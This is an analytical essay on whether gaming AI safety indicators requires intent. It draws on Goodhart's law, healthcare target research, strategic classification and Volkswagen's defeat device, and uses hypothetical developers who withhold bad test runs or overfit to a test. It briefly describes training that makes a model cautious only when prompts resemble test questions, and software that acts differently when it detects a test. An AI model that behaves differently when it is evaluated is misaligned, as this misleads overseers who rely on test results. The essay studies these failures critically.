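# Whether Gaming a Safety Indicator Requires Intent: Strategic and Structural Forms of Goodhart's Law

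## Safety indicators and why they stop working as targets

A safety indicator is something observable that people use as evidence of how safe an AI developer or its model is, such as a test score, a published policy or a grade on a scorecard. The goal is actual safety. An indicator can stop reflecting its goal, and this tends to happen once the indicator becomes a target. Economists and social scientists call this tendency Goodhart's law and have studied it for decades in schools, hospitals and government statistics. If an AI developer's indicators improve but its safety does not, has the developer cheated, or can this also happen when people work honestly?

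Outsiders need indicators because they cannot observe safety directly. Nobody can inspect a model and read off how likely it is to help someone build a weapon, or to deceive a user in a job it hasn't yet been given. A developer's staff face this difficulty too, but they can experiment on the model before release and see the tests that went badly. A regulator, a customer or a journalist mostly sees what the company chooses to publish. According to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, an indicator in the strict sense is a set of statistics that works as a "proxy or metaphor" for something people cannot measure directly. Here the word also covers plain facts that outsiders rely on, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy.

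Evidence of this kind may soon help decide whether a model can be released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills, one of them still a discussion draft as of December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, one of the three, would require approval before any advanced model goes on sale. A developer that needs a good result to release its product has a reason to care about the result apart from any concern for safety.

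### What a safety scorecard contains

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, combines 37 indicators into a single scorecard in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

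The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, including research papers, company documents, test results and news reports. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then gave the companies a letter grade in each domain, although not every reviewer graded every domain. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

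The six domains group the indicators by subject. Grouping them instead by what they record (test results, published documents, or conduct) makes it easier to see how an indicator might diverge from its goal.

Only four of the 37 indicators are scores that a model earns on safety tests. One is HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford that checks, among other things, whether a model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest score, 0.98 out of 1, just above the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the company's overall grade was a D- (0.87). Z.ai also received a D- overall, although its model led with 0.94 on AIR-Bench, a second Stanford test that measures how often a model refuses requests it ought to refuse. These results are not evidence that either company manipulated a test. The reviewers weighed many other matters, and neither company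 has published a safety framework. But a company can evidently earn a nearly perfect test score and still do poorly overall, and reviewers themselves described passing such tests as clearing "basic functionality".

Published documents include safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, descriptions of how a model should behave, and reports to governments. In a safety framework, a company states what dangers it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. An outsider can read these documents closely and still not know whether anyone follows them. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks for quality while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and reviewers counted the agreement against the company. Companies can also change their documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or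 dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model came close to a danger line. The institute also compared what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had promised with how their companies behaved, and called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice.

Conduct indicators cover what a company does, including whether it lets independent experts test a model before release, how it responds when a product causes serious harm, and how it treats employees who raise concerns. These indicators are the closest to the goal and the hardest to check. The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Some of these indicators are also very easy to satisfy. For example, one of the 37 indicators records whether a company filled in the institute's own survey.

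The Index is a target by design, because it is meant to influence the companies it grades. On the web page for the same edition, the Future of Life Institute lists steps each company could take to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Listing these steps is sensible, since a grade that nobody tries to improve would do little good.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had been trying to steer their economies by setting targets for money supply growth, relying on relationships that had held in past data but then broke down. The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces Goodhart's recollection that some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but that, remarkably, the breakdowns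 looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He commented, as a humorous aside, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Steele (1999) argues in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities in data, not false patterns. These regularities depend, however, on the institutions in place when people collected the data, and a policy built on a regularity may change those institutions. Suppose that models with good scores on a deception test have so far also behaved well with real users. That may be a sound finding about a period in which nobody trained models with the test in mind. Once developers train for the test, the finding describes conditions that no longer exist.

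The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea independently, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) dates Campbell's version first. Campbell was writing in the 1970s about social statistics such as the unemployment rate. The more a society uses such a number to make decisions, Campbell argued, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell was claiming both that the number becomes worse evidence and that the activity it measures gets worse. In Campbell's example, school achievement tests give useful information about pupils whose teachers aim at general competence, but when the scores become the purpose of teaching, they lose their value and the teaching suffers.

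The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them, even if nobody cheats.

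People often treat the three statements as interchangeable, but they differ in whether they suggest that someone is at fault, which matters for AI developers. Campbell writes of corruption pressure, which suggests people distorting a number under pressure. Goodhart says that a regularity collapses when it is used for control, and he blames no one. Strathern gives no cause. Saying that a developer's test score has "fallen to Goodhart's law" could therefore be an accusation or a remark about statistics.

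### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, tried to clear up the ambiguity in Goodhart's law by separating four ways a measure can fail. They observe that Goodhart's original sentence was quite specific and that later readers stretched it, perhaps until its meaning became unclear. In their usage, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measure destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. They call the person who uses the measure to guide decisions the regulator, whether or not that person works for a government. Garrabrant had earlier illustrated these four ways with basketball, where height is correlated with ability.

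- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. The tallest candidates are not the best players.
- *Extremal*: at extreme values of the measure, the relationship seen at ordinary values no longer holds. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: the regulator acts in a way that moves the measure without moving the goal, or that disturbs whatever linked them. Practising basketball does not make anyone taller.
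- *Adversarial*: someone else, whose goals differ from the regulator's, acts so as to break the relationship. Players lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal failure are easy to confuse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares the difference between them to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional error is present throughout the familiar range, and ordinary statistics can correct for much of it. Extremal failure occurs when optimisation leaves that range, often abruptly, and is harder to predict. Calculating how much damage selection on a noisy score can do requires no information about anyone's motives.

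Only the adversarial mechanism needs an opponent. The other three can make an indicator fail even when a regulator works alone, is honest and sincerely wants to achieve the goal. An opponent need not lie, however. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the "cobra effect" as adversarial. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The breeders in the story handed in real snakes and the count was accurate, but they wanted the reward rather than fewer cobras.

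The boundary also depends on who is acting. When a teacher alters test scores, Manheim and Garrabrant treat the case as causal if the teacher also sets the goals, because the teacher is then the regulator and has only spoiled the measure. They treat it as adversarial if the teacher answers to someone else who relies on the scores. An AI developer is often in both positions, because it uses a test to guide its own training and then reports the result to outsiders.

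*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that the adversarial type is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics. The second objection was later more or less withdrawn, but it still helps show that the types overlap. An adversary usually works through one of the other mechanisms, for instance by choosing the luckiest of many results. A statistical explanation for a misleading score therefore does not clear the developer who reported it.

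### Three developers with the same result

In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C sell similar models, and each runs the same public test on its own model and publishes the result. The test gives the model simulated office tasks and counts how often the model tells its user that a task is finished when it is not. Last year each developer reported this misbehaviour in 20% of test runs, and this year each reports 5%.

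Developer A's staff ran the test many times under different settings, withheld the runs that went badly and published the rest. They did not improve the model, and they know that the full set of runs still comes out at about 20%.

Developer B trained its model hard against this one behaviour because the test measures it. The 5% figure is accurate. But B's staff came to equate safety work with lowering the score, and they let other work lapse, including work on whether the model deletes files without asking. In those areas the model is as risky as before, or riskier, though the staff sincerely believe they have made it safe.

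Developer C wanted a model that reports honestly on its work in all settings. The model now rarely makes false reports in office tasks like those in the test, but it makes them as often as it did last year in long unsupervised jobs, which the test does not include. C does not know this because it has not checked the model's reports on those jobs.

A's case is a strategic failure, in which the indicator stops tracking the goal because someone tries to make it look better than the facts warrant. B's and C's cases are structural failures, in which the indicator stops tracking the goal because of incentives, selection or statistics, without anyone trying to mislead. Both terms are working labels, not established ones. B and C acted in good faith, meaning that they did not want to mislead anyone and believed their work served the goal.

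A customer who sees only the published figures sees the same fall for all three developers. The customer would be wrong to conclude that any of the models has become safe. A's model still misbehaves on the test itself, B's misbehaves in ways the test doesn't measure, and C's misbehaves in situations the test doesn't cover. Some people would say that all three developers gamed the indicator, while others would say only A did.

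## What counts as gaming, and whether intent is part of it

People who disagree about whether developers B and C gamed the test may agree on all the facts and differ only over what "gaming" means. Several definitions come from research on hospital targets. England set emergency departments a target of four hours to deal with patients, New Zealand set one of six hours, and researchers had to decide which hospital responses counted as gaming. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) compares three definitions, one based on behaviour, one on motive and one on consequences.

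### Definitions from research on hospital targets

*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) gives the behavioural definition of gaming, which is making performance on the measured dimension "appear better, when in fact it is not". Developer A did this, because its model still misreports in about 20% of runs and the published figure is 5%. Developer B did not, because its model does misreport less often on the test. B's conduct is what Kelman and Friedman call "effort substitution", which means putting less effort into whatever nobody measures. Developer C fits neither term, since it neglected nothing and the tested behaviour improved.

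Whether C avoided gaming the test depends on how broadly one describes the measured dimension. If the test measures false reports in office tasks, C's model is as good as it looks, but if it measures honesty about work in general, the 5% figure makes the model look more honest than it is. The definition also doesn't clearly exclude accidents. If an unnoticed bug in a developer's scoring software inflated its results, the developer would in one sense have "made" its performance appear better, but few people would say it had gamed anything.

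Mannion and Braithwaite (2012) make motive central to gaming. Their review, *Unintended consequences of performance measurement in healthcare*, lists 20 ways in which performance measurement went wrong in the National Health Service. Tenbensel and colleagues quote Mannion and Braithwaite's definition of gaming as altering behaviour or reporting "in order to obtain strategic advantage". A fits this definition because it altered its reporting for advantage. B is harder to judge, because its staff's good faith rules out an aim to mislead but not an aim to win customers. If B's managers wanted a lower score because a large customer had asked for one, B altered its behaviour for strategic advantage, even if its staff sincerely believed in the work. But any company that improves a product to sell more of it does the same. Taken literally, the definition covers almost every response to an incentive,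 including good ones, unless "strategic advantage" means an advantage that the company has not earned.

Zoe Radnor's definition of gaming, which Tenbensel and colleagues also quote, depends on consequences. An organisation games a target when its activities allow it to meet the target but lead to "unintended consequences" for the service it provides. Radnor's typology of such activities, *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated* (2008), accordingly ranks them by their impact. B fits this definition most clearly, because it met its target but let other safety work lapse, and nobody intended the risks that followed. A is surprisingly hard to classify as gaming. Withholding bad runs changes a published number but not the model, so any harm comes later, through customers who trust the number, and A could foresee that harm. C's training made nothing worse. A definition based on harmful side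 effects can therefore miss A, the only developer that set out to deceive.

For Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, gaming is "reactive subversion". They give two examples, "hitting the target and missing the point" and reducing performance where no target applies. The second example describes B if its neglected work made the model riskier. Yet Bevan and Hood also sort the people who work under targets into four types according to motive:

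- *Saints* volunteer their own shortcomings, even if they do not share all the goals of whoever sets the targets.
- *Honest triers* broadly share those goals. They do not advertise their failures, but they do not spin the data either.
- *Reactive gamers* broadly share the goals too, but they game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity.
- *Rational maniacs* do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

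Bevan and Hood state that saints and honest triers will not game targets. B's staff look like honest triers, yet B seems to meet the definition of gaming. The word "subversion" in that definition suggests a will to undermine the target, which B's staff lacked. On that reading, B has a measurement problem and is not gaming. Bevan and Hood's example of honest triers is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which in the 1990s did not try to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery unit. The official inquiry wrote that the story was "not an account of bad people". Honest staff can evidently produce terrible results, so establishing that they were not gaming does not establish that patients were safe.

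Actors can also move between the four types. Bevan and Hood expect some honest triers to learn that refusing to game puts them at a disadvantage, and to become reactive gamers. A developer might start in B's position and end up in A's without any single decision to change.

*Incentivizing performance in health care*, a later review of the side effects of performance management, defines "gaming" as deliberate manipulation of behaviour to look like a better performer, and "misrepresentation" as deliberate manipulation of data. By these definitions, A misrepresented its results but did not game them, even though A is the developer everyone would accuse of gaming. B has "tunnel vision", a focus on what is measured at the expense of what is not. C's case is closest to "misinterpretation", in which people draw wrong conclusions from a figure because they do not understand the measure. The mistake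 is then made by whoever reads too much into the score, which may include C itself.

Tenbensel and colleagues prefer a broader definition of gaming that includes falsifying data. They also count a practice they call clinically legitimate. When family doctors referred patients to hospital, some staff sent them almost immediately to a short-stay unit. The hospital still recorded very short emergency visits, which improved its figures, even though emergency staff had not cared for these patients. Staff may have had good medical reasons for moving them, so under the New Zealand definition the practice is gaming because of its effect on the count.

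### The causal definition

Computer scientists study the same problem in the field of strategic classification, where people know that an algorithm is judging them and change their behaviour to get a better result. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *Causal Strategic Classification* that the standard model assumes these changes never affect what the algorithm is meant to predict, so every response counts as gaming. This assumption is clearly wrong in many real cases. For example, a student who studies the syllabus to pass an exam gets a better mark and also knows more.

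*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) had already described the structure in legal terms, calling the goal a "key characteristic" and the indicator a proxy. For example, a court deciding whether a driver was impaired relies on the alcohol in the driver's breath or blood, which is a very close but imperfect proxy for impairment.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally defined the difference between gaming and improvement. In their running example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs partly by their contributions to open-source software, and an applicant who learns this starts to contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, both the applicant's skill and the company's prediction of it rise, and the applicant has improved. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra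 contributions raise the prediction but not the skill, and the applicant has gamed the rule. The applicant does the same thing for the same reason in both cases, so whether it counts as gaming depends only on whether contributing causes skill.

To apply the definition, one has to ask what a person's *Y* would be if that person changed features in response to the rule, given the features that he or she started with. For a rule *f*, Miller and colleagues average the answer over the whole population and subtract the average before anyone adapted:

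*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people adapt to *f*] − E[*Y* before they adapt]

Here E is the expected, or average, value. The rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is above zero and gaming otherwise. The formula classifies the rule by its average effect, and a second version does the same for people who share the same starting features. A rule that nobody responds to technically encourages gaming, because its *I*(*f*) is zero.

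Developer A is an easy case, because its published figure changed and its model did not. The verdict on B depends on what *Y* stands for. If *Y* is honesty in office tasks, B improved. If *Y* is the overall safety of the model, B improved only if the fall in false reports outweighs any added risk in the areas B neglected. Because the definition requires *Y* to be a single quantity and safety involves several, somebody has to decide how many false reports are as bad as one deleted file.

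### A worked example

It would be convenient if one could detect gaming by checking whether the rule relies on a feature that has no causal effect on *Y*. Miller and colleagues give an example in which this check fails. Their variables are abstract, but one can read *X* as a developer's broad safety training, *Y* as the actual safety of its model and *Z* as its score on a safety test. Each variable equals the one before it plus some random noise:

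*Y* = *X* + noise, and *Z* = *Y* + noise

Training affects safety, and safety affects the score, but raising the score by some trick does nothing for safety. The rule looks only at *Z*. The developer cares only about the score, and it can change its training by an amount *a* and its score by an amount *b*. Its benefit is *b*, and its cost is

½(*C*₁₁*a*² + 2*C*₁₂*ab* + *C*₂₂*b*²)

where the three constants satisfy *C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂² = 1. The important constant is *C*₁₂, which describes how the two kinds of work interact. If it is negative, doing more of one makes the other cheaper. If it is positive, they compete, for instance for the same staff.

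The developer chooses *a* and *b* to maximize benefit minus cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives *C*₁₁*a* + *C*₁₂*b* = 0 and *C*₁₂*a* + *C*₂₂*b* = 1, so *a* = −*C*₁₂ and *b* = *C*₁₁. Since safety rises one for one with training, *I*(*f*) = −*C*₁₂.

If *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are both 1.25 and *C*₁₂ is −0.75, the developer raises its training by 0.75 and its score by 1.25, and the model becomes safer by 0.75. The developer does this purely out of self-interest, since its benefit minus its cost is 0.625, compared with at most 0.4 from working on the score alone. If *C*₁₂ is instead +0.75 and everything else stays the same, the score still rises by 1.25, but the developer cuts its training and safety falls by 0.75. The developer's motive and the rule it faces are the same in both cases, and only the difference in costs determines whether the model becomes safer or more dangerous. The second case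 resembles B, where work on the score displaced other safety work, except that B's staff thought they were making the model safe.

Even in the favourable case, the score rises by 1.25 and safety by only 0.75, so anyone who treats the two as equal will overestimate the gain in safety. A rule can therefore encourage improvement, in Miller and colleagues' sense, while the indicator becomes less accurate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld make a similar point about algorithms: any change in the true outcome, good or bad, can make a predictor worse, so whether people have improved is a separate question from whether the prediction still works.

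Calculating *I*(*f*) requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that finding rules which reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes in general. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model that doesn't require sorting features into causal and non-causal ones in advance. The model allows for both manipulation and real improvement, and when people raise a feature, this never lowers their chance of being truly qualified. But it assumes that the relationship between features and qualifications stays the same after people respond to the rule. This may be reasonable for coursework that prepares students for a degree, but for a safety test it amounts to assuming that Goodhart's law doesn't apply.

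The causal definition does not require an intention to deceive, but it does assume that people know the rule and respond to it in order to score well. B did this when it trained its model against one behaviour because the test measured that behaviour. C was trying to make its model honest everywhere and would have done the same work without the test, so strictly speaking the definition does not cover it. Deciding whether a developer can game a test without aiming at it requires a different argument.

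### Does gaming require an aim?

The case for saying that it does is short:

1. To game a rule is to act on it for advantage.
2. To act for advantage is to have an aim.
3. So where nobody has an aim, nobody is gaming.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which ordinary usage supports. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, note that in the literature on algorithms, gaming "commonly refers to behaviour that intentionally alters the proxies". *Gaming the System*, a study of teaching software, counts behaviour as gaming only if people use a system in ways its designers did not intend, seek a benefit, and have goals that conflict with those of the system. Pupils who tick every box until the software accepts an answer meet all three conditions. People who merely give in to pressure and adapt to what the system rewards are complying, which falls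 "below gaming".

Hill's blog post, also titled *Gaming the System*, is more permissive. It describes gaming as opportunism by someone who may just be trying to get something done, "with or without understanding of the system's objective". In Hill's formal sketch, a successful piece of gaming is something that a system's rules accept but its designers do not want. C's model would qualify, since it passes the test and is not the generally honest model that the test's designers hoped for. However, Hill's full definition also requires an agent to discover and exploit the gap between what the rules accept and what the designers want, and C did not discover that gap.

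The first premise would be better worded as "to act on it in order to change its verdict" than as "to act on it for advantage". Bambauer and Zarsky observe that people game systems for altruistic as well as self-serving reasons, and sometimes in protest. A person who feeds an algorithm false data in protest wants no advantage but does have an aim. The conclusion still follows from the new wording, which also makes clear that having an aim does not require a bad motive. Miller and colleagues remark that calling something gaming often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system.

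The second premise is nearly a truism, and rejecting it requires using "for" in an unusual sense. A biologist may say that a moth has dull wings for camouflage, although no moth planned them. The wings are dull because moths with brighter wings were eaten more often.

The main objection to the argument is that selection can shape an organisation's practices without anyone intending the result, as it shaped the moth's wings. A developer might try 40 training methods over several years and keep the ones whose models did best on safety tests. Its staff want safe models and regard the tests as evidence of safety. But some of the methods they keep raise scores only by making a model cautious when a prompt resembles a test question. Nobody looked for such methods or knows that they work this way. Yet the developer's training now fits the test as well as if someone had designed it to beat the test,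 much as selection can shape results in models where no one is trying to cheat.

Defenders of the argument can reply that this should be called something else, such as effort substitution, tunnel vision or measure fixation. They are right about the word, because most people use "gaming" as an accusation, and it is unfair to accuse staff who were not trying to do anything to the test. But changing the word doesn't make the score any more trustworthy. A regulator who concludes that a result is sound because nobody gamed the test is making a mistake, and using another name would not prevent it.

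The argument shows only that gaming requires an aim, which can simply be to score well. It therefore clears C but not B, whose staff set out to lower the score. Clearing B as well would require a stronger premise, such as that gaming means seeking a result one knows the facts do not warrant. That would make gaming the same thing as strategic failure and leave A as the only culprit. It would also exclude much of what people ordinarily call gaming, such as a teacher drilling pupils on last year's exam questions in the belief that this is good teaching. Most of the disagreement over the three developers comes from whether people take gaming to require an aim to mislead, which would clear B, or only an aim to score well.

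The intent to game an indicator may also belong to someone other than the person who acts on it. The New Zealand researchers studied four hospitals and attributed high levels of gaming more to the strategies of senior managers than to the motives of frontline staff. A nurse who moves a patient to a short-stay unit under a standing rule may not be thinking about the target, but the manager may have written the rule mainly to meet it. Similarly, someone who interviewed an AI developer's engineers could find only good faith, even though an executive had chosen which test runs to publish.

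### Crossing effect with motive

The definitions disagree partly because some refer to what happened to the goal and others to what people wanted. Either can change without the other, as a table with a fourth developer, D, shows.

| | Safety improves | Safety does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer cares only about the indicator** | D follows a scorecard's advice purely to raise its grade, and its model becomes safer | A withholds its bad test runs |
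| **The developer acts in good faith** | C, in situations like those in the test | B, if the work it neglected cancels out the gain |

D's cell is easy to overlook. Suppose that D's managers do not care about safety but need a better grade to win a government contract. The scorecard gives credit for letting independent experts test a model before release, so D invites some in. They find that the model will help a user break into a hospital's computers. D fixes the flaw because it would lose the contract if a report of an unfixed flaw were published. D acted throughout for strategic advantage, so it gamed the scorecard on a literal reading of Mannion and Braithwaite's definition. On the causal definition it improved, and on Kelman and Friedman's it did not game the scorecard, because its performance is as good as it appears.

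England's four-hour target is the closest real case. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied visits to emergency departments between 2011 and 2013. Hospitals had strong reasons to care about the number itself. Managers who repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs, and in 2011–12 a hospital that missed it in a given week paid $300 for every late patient, compared with an average income of $140 per patient. NBER's summary of the study, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), reports that under the target a visit was 2.5 times more likely to end in the ten minutes before the four-hour mark than in any other ten-minute window.

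The target applied to the whole country, so there were no unaffected hospitals for comparison. The economists instead estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without the spike at four hours, and compared the real outcomes with that estimate. They assumed that the patients doctors hurried through were not unusually healthy or sick to begin with. They checked this against the patients' recorded characteristics and found no difference, though patients could still differ in ways nobody recorded.

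They found that the target distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests, and the probability that a patient was admitted to a ward rose by 12%. The extra patients received little treatment, which suggests that many of the admissions were placeholders made to meet the target. Yet affected patients waited 19 minutes less (21 in the version that Gruber and colleagues published in 2023), and their death rate over the next 30 days fell by 14%. When the economists compared groups of patients, the fall in deaths varied between groups for whom the target had changed waiting times by different amounts, but not between groups for whom it had mainly changed the chance of admission. This suggests that shorter waits saved the lives and that the placeholder admissions contributed little.

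This is good evidence that people who chase a number can achieve what it stands for, even while they distort other things to reach it. It does not show that the doctors were cynical, because the study measured what they did and not what they wanted. Many presumably cared about both the clock and the patient. Researchers would disagree about whether the placeholder admissions were gaming. Tenbensel and colleagues count it as gaming when a hospital moves patients to short-stay units to avoid missing the target. Under Kelman and Friedman's definition, however, performance on the measured dimension really improves if a patient really leaves the emergency department sooner. Their own study of all 155 English hospital trusts found dramatic reductions in waiting between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. It covered earlier years than the later study and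 may have looked for different distortions, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

D's motive still matters, mainly because it helps predict what D will do next. If the scorecard no longer gave credit for independent testing, D would probably stop inviting the experts, whereas a developer that wanted to find flaws would have a reason to continue.

### Three questions to keep apart

To ask whether a developer gamed an indicator is to ask several things at once, and the answers can differ. It is clearer to ask them separately:

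- Did the indicator and the goal part? This concerns the evidence, and one can investigate it without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing the score with safety in situations that the test leaves out.
- Did someone's conduct cause them to part? This concerns causes, and the conduct may be perfectly honest.
- In what state of mind did that person act? The possibilities range from an intention to deceive, through carelessness, to a reasonable mistake, and these degrees of fault matter mostly for blame.

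The answers to the first two questions are yes for both A and B, but A intended to mislead and B acted in good faith. D's grade and its safety both rose. If they rose by similar amounts, the answer to the first question is no, and D's cynicism is no reason to distrust the grade. C's score diverged from its model's general honesty, but the second question has no simple answer because C trained the model and never checked its long unsupervised jobs, while the test's designers left such jobs out.

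The question of intent does not always apply. If a customer buys from whichever of 30 honest developers scored highest on a noisy test, luck has probably inflated the winning score, as in regressional failure. Nobody at the winning company caused that error, deliberately or otherwise.

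## Deliberate manipulation of a measure

A failure is strategic when the indicator looks better than the facts warrant, someone's conduct made it look that way, and that person knew the facts did not warrant it. It does not require lying or breaking a law. Wanting a good score is not enough, since developer B wanted one too. An attempt at manipulation that leaves the indicator unchanged does not count either, because the indicator still tracks its goal.

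People can manipulate the data behind a measure, its definitions, the choice of results to publish, the conduct it records, or the target itself. Suppose a developer runs the same office-task test as developers A, B and C. Its staff could do any of the following:

- *Falsify data*: they change the count from 20 false reports in 100 runs to 5.
- *Choose a favourable definition*: they decide that a report is false only if the model did none of the task, and most of the 20 no longer count.
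- *Report selectively*: they run the test many times and publish the best result, as developer A did.
- *Alter behaviour only when observed*: they program the product to recognise the test and to double-check the model's reports only then.
- *Change the target*: they had promised not to sell a model that misreports in more than 5% of runs, and they raise the limit to 25%.

Only falsification produces a false number, so an auditor could find every published figure accurate after any of the other four. Honest people also have to choose definitions, decide what to publish and revise mistaken targets. Whether someone who does these things is manipulating the measure depends on what they knew and on what their audience took the figure to mean.

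### English hospitals and ambulances under the star ratings

From 2001, England's Department of Health published a star rating for each NHS trust, the local bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, and managers of badly rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

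The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance trusts had a target from 1996 of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. After this became a key target in the star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 hardly any patients in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

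Inspectors also found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls declines fairly smoothly as the response time gets longer. Instead, some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had entered responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight.

Other responses exploited definitions. Hospitals had to move emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, so staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations only while someone was measuring their performance.

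In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. A separate investigation found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure, while other cases looked deliberate.

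The manipulation that hurt patients most did not always involve falsification. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Its figure for new appointments could still have been accurate. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, partly because nobody systematically audited the data. Patient surveys give a rough idea. In 2002–03, when most hospitals officially saw at least 90% of emergency patients within four hours, 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly. By 2004–05 the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the rise in the survey figure suggests that the service did improve, and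 the gap between the two figures suggests that the official one overstated how good it had become.

#### How honesty becomes costly

Suppose two ambulance trusts each reach 70% of urgent calls within eight minutes and another 8% during the ninth minute. One records the ninth-minute calls as on time, reports 78% and meets the target. The other reports 70% and misses it, so its manager risks dismissal even though the two services are equally fast.

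Bevan and Hood expect pressure of this kind to turn both saints and honest triers into reactive gamers, and compare the process to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. Their example of a saint is St George's, a London hospital trust that twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the work before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Their reactive gamers include local health bodies with a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Many met it by refusing to book appointments further ahead. Their rational maniac is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

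In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. Bevan and Hood believe that the share was growing, but the studies are much weaker evidence for this, because each measured manipulation at one time or over a short period and none followed the same managers from honesty into gaming. The theory is plausible, and the ambulance example shows why a decent manager might give in, but the hospital evidence mainly establishes that gaming was common.

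### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an unusually clear case of intent because the company admitted it in writing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepts as true. According to the statement, supervisors overseeing the design of a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 realised that the company could not build one that both met strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough customers. Engineers working for them then wrote software to defeat the official test.

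Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls fully when it recognised that sequence and cut them back on the road. There, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit according to the plea agreement, or up to 40 times according to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars sold in the United States at about 590,000.

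The laboratory readings could be accurate, because the cars were cleaner on the test rollers. Volkswagen made the cars behave differently during tests, then lied about it when it applied for permission to sell them.

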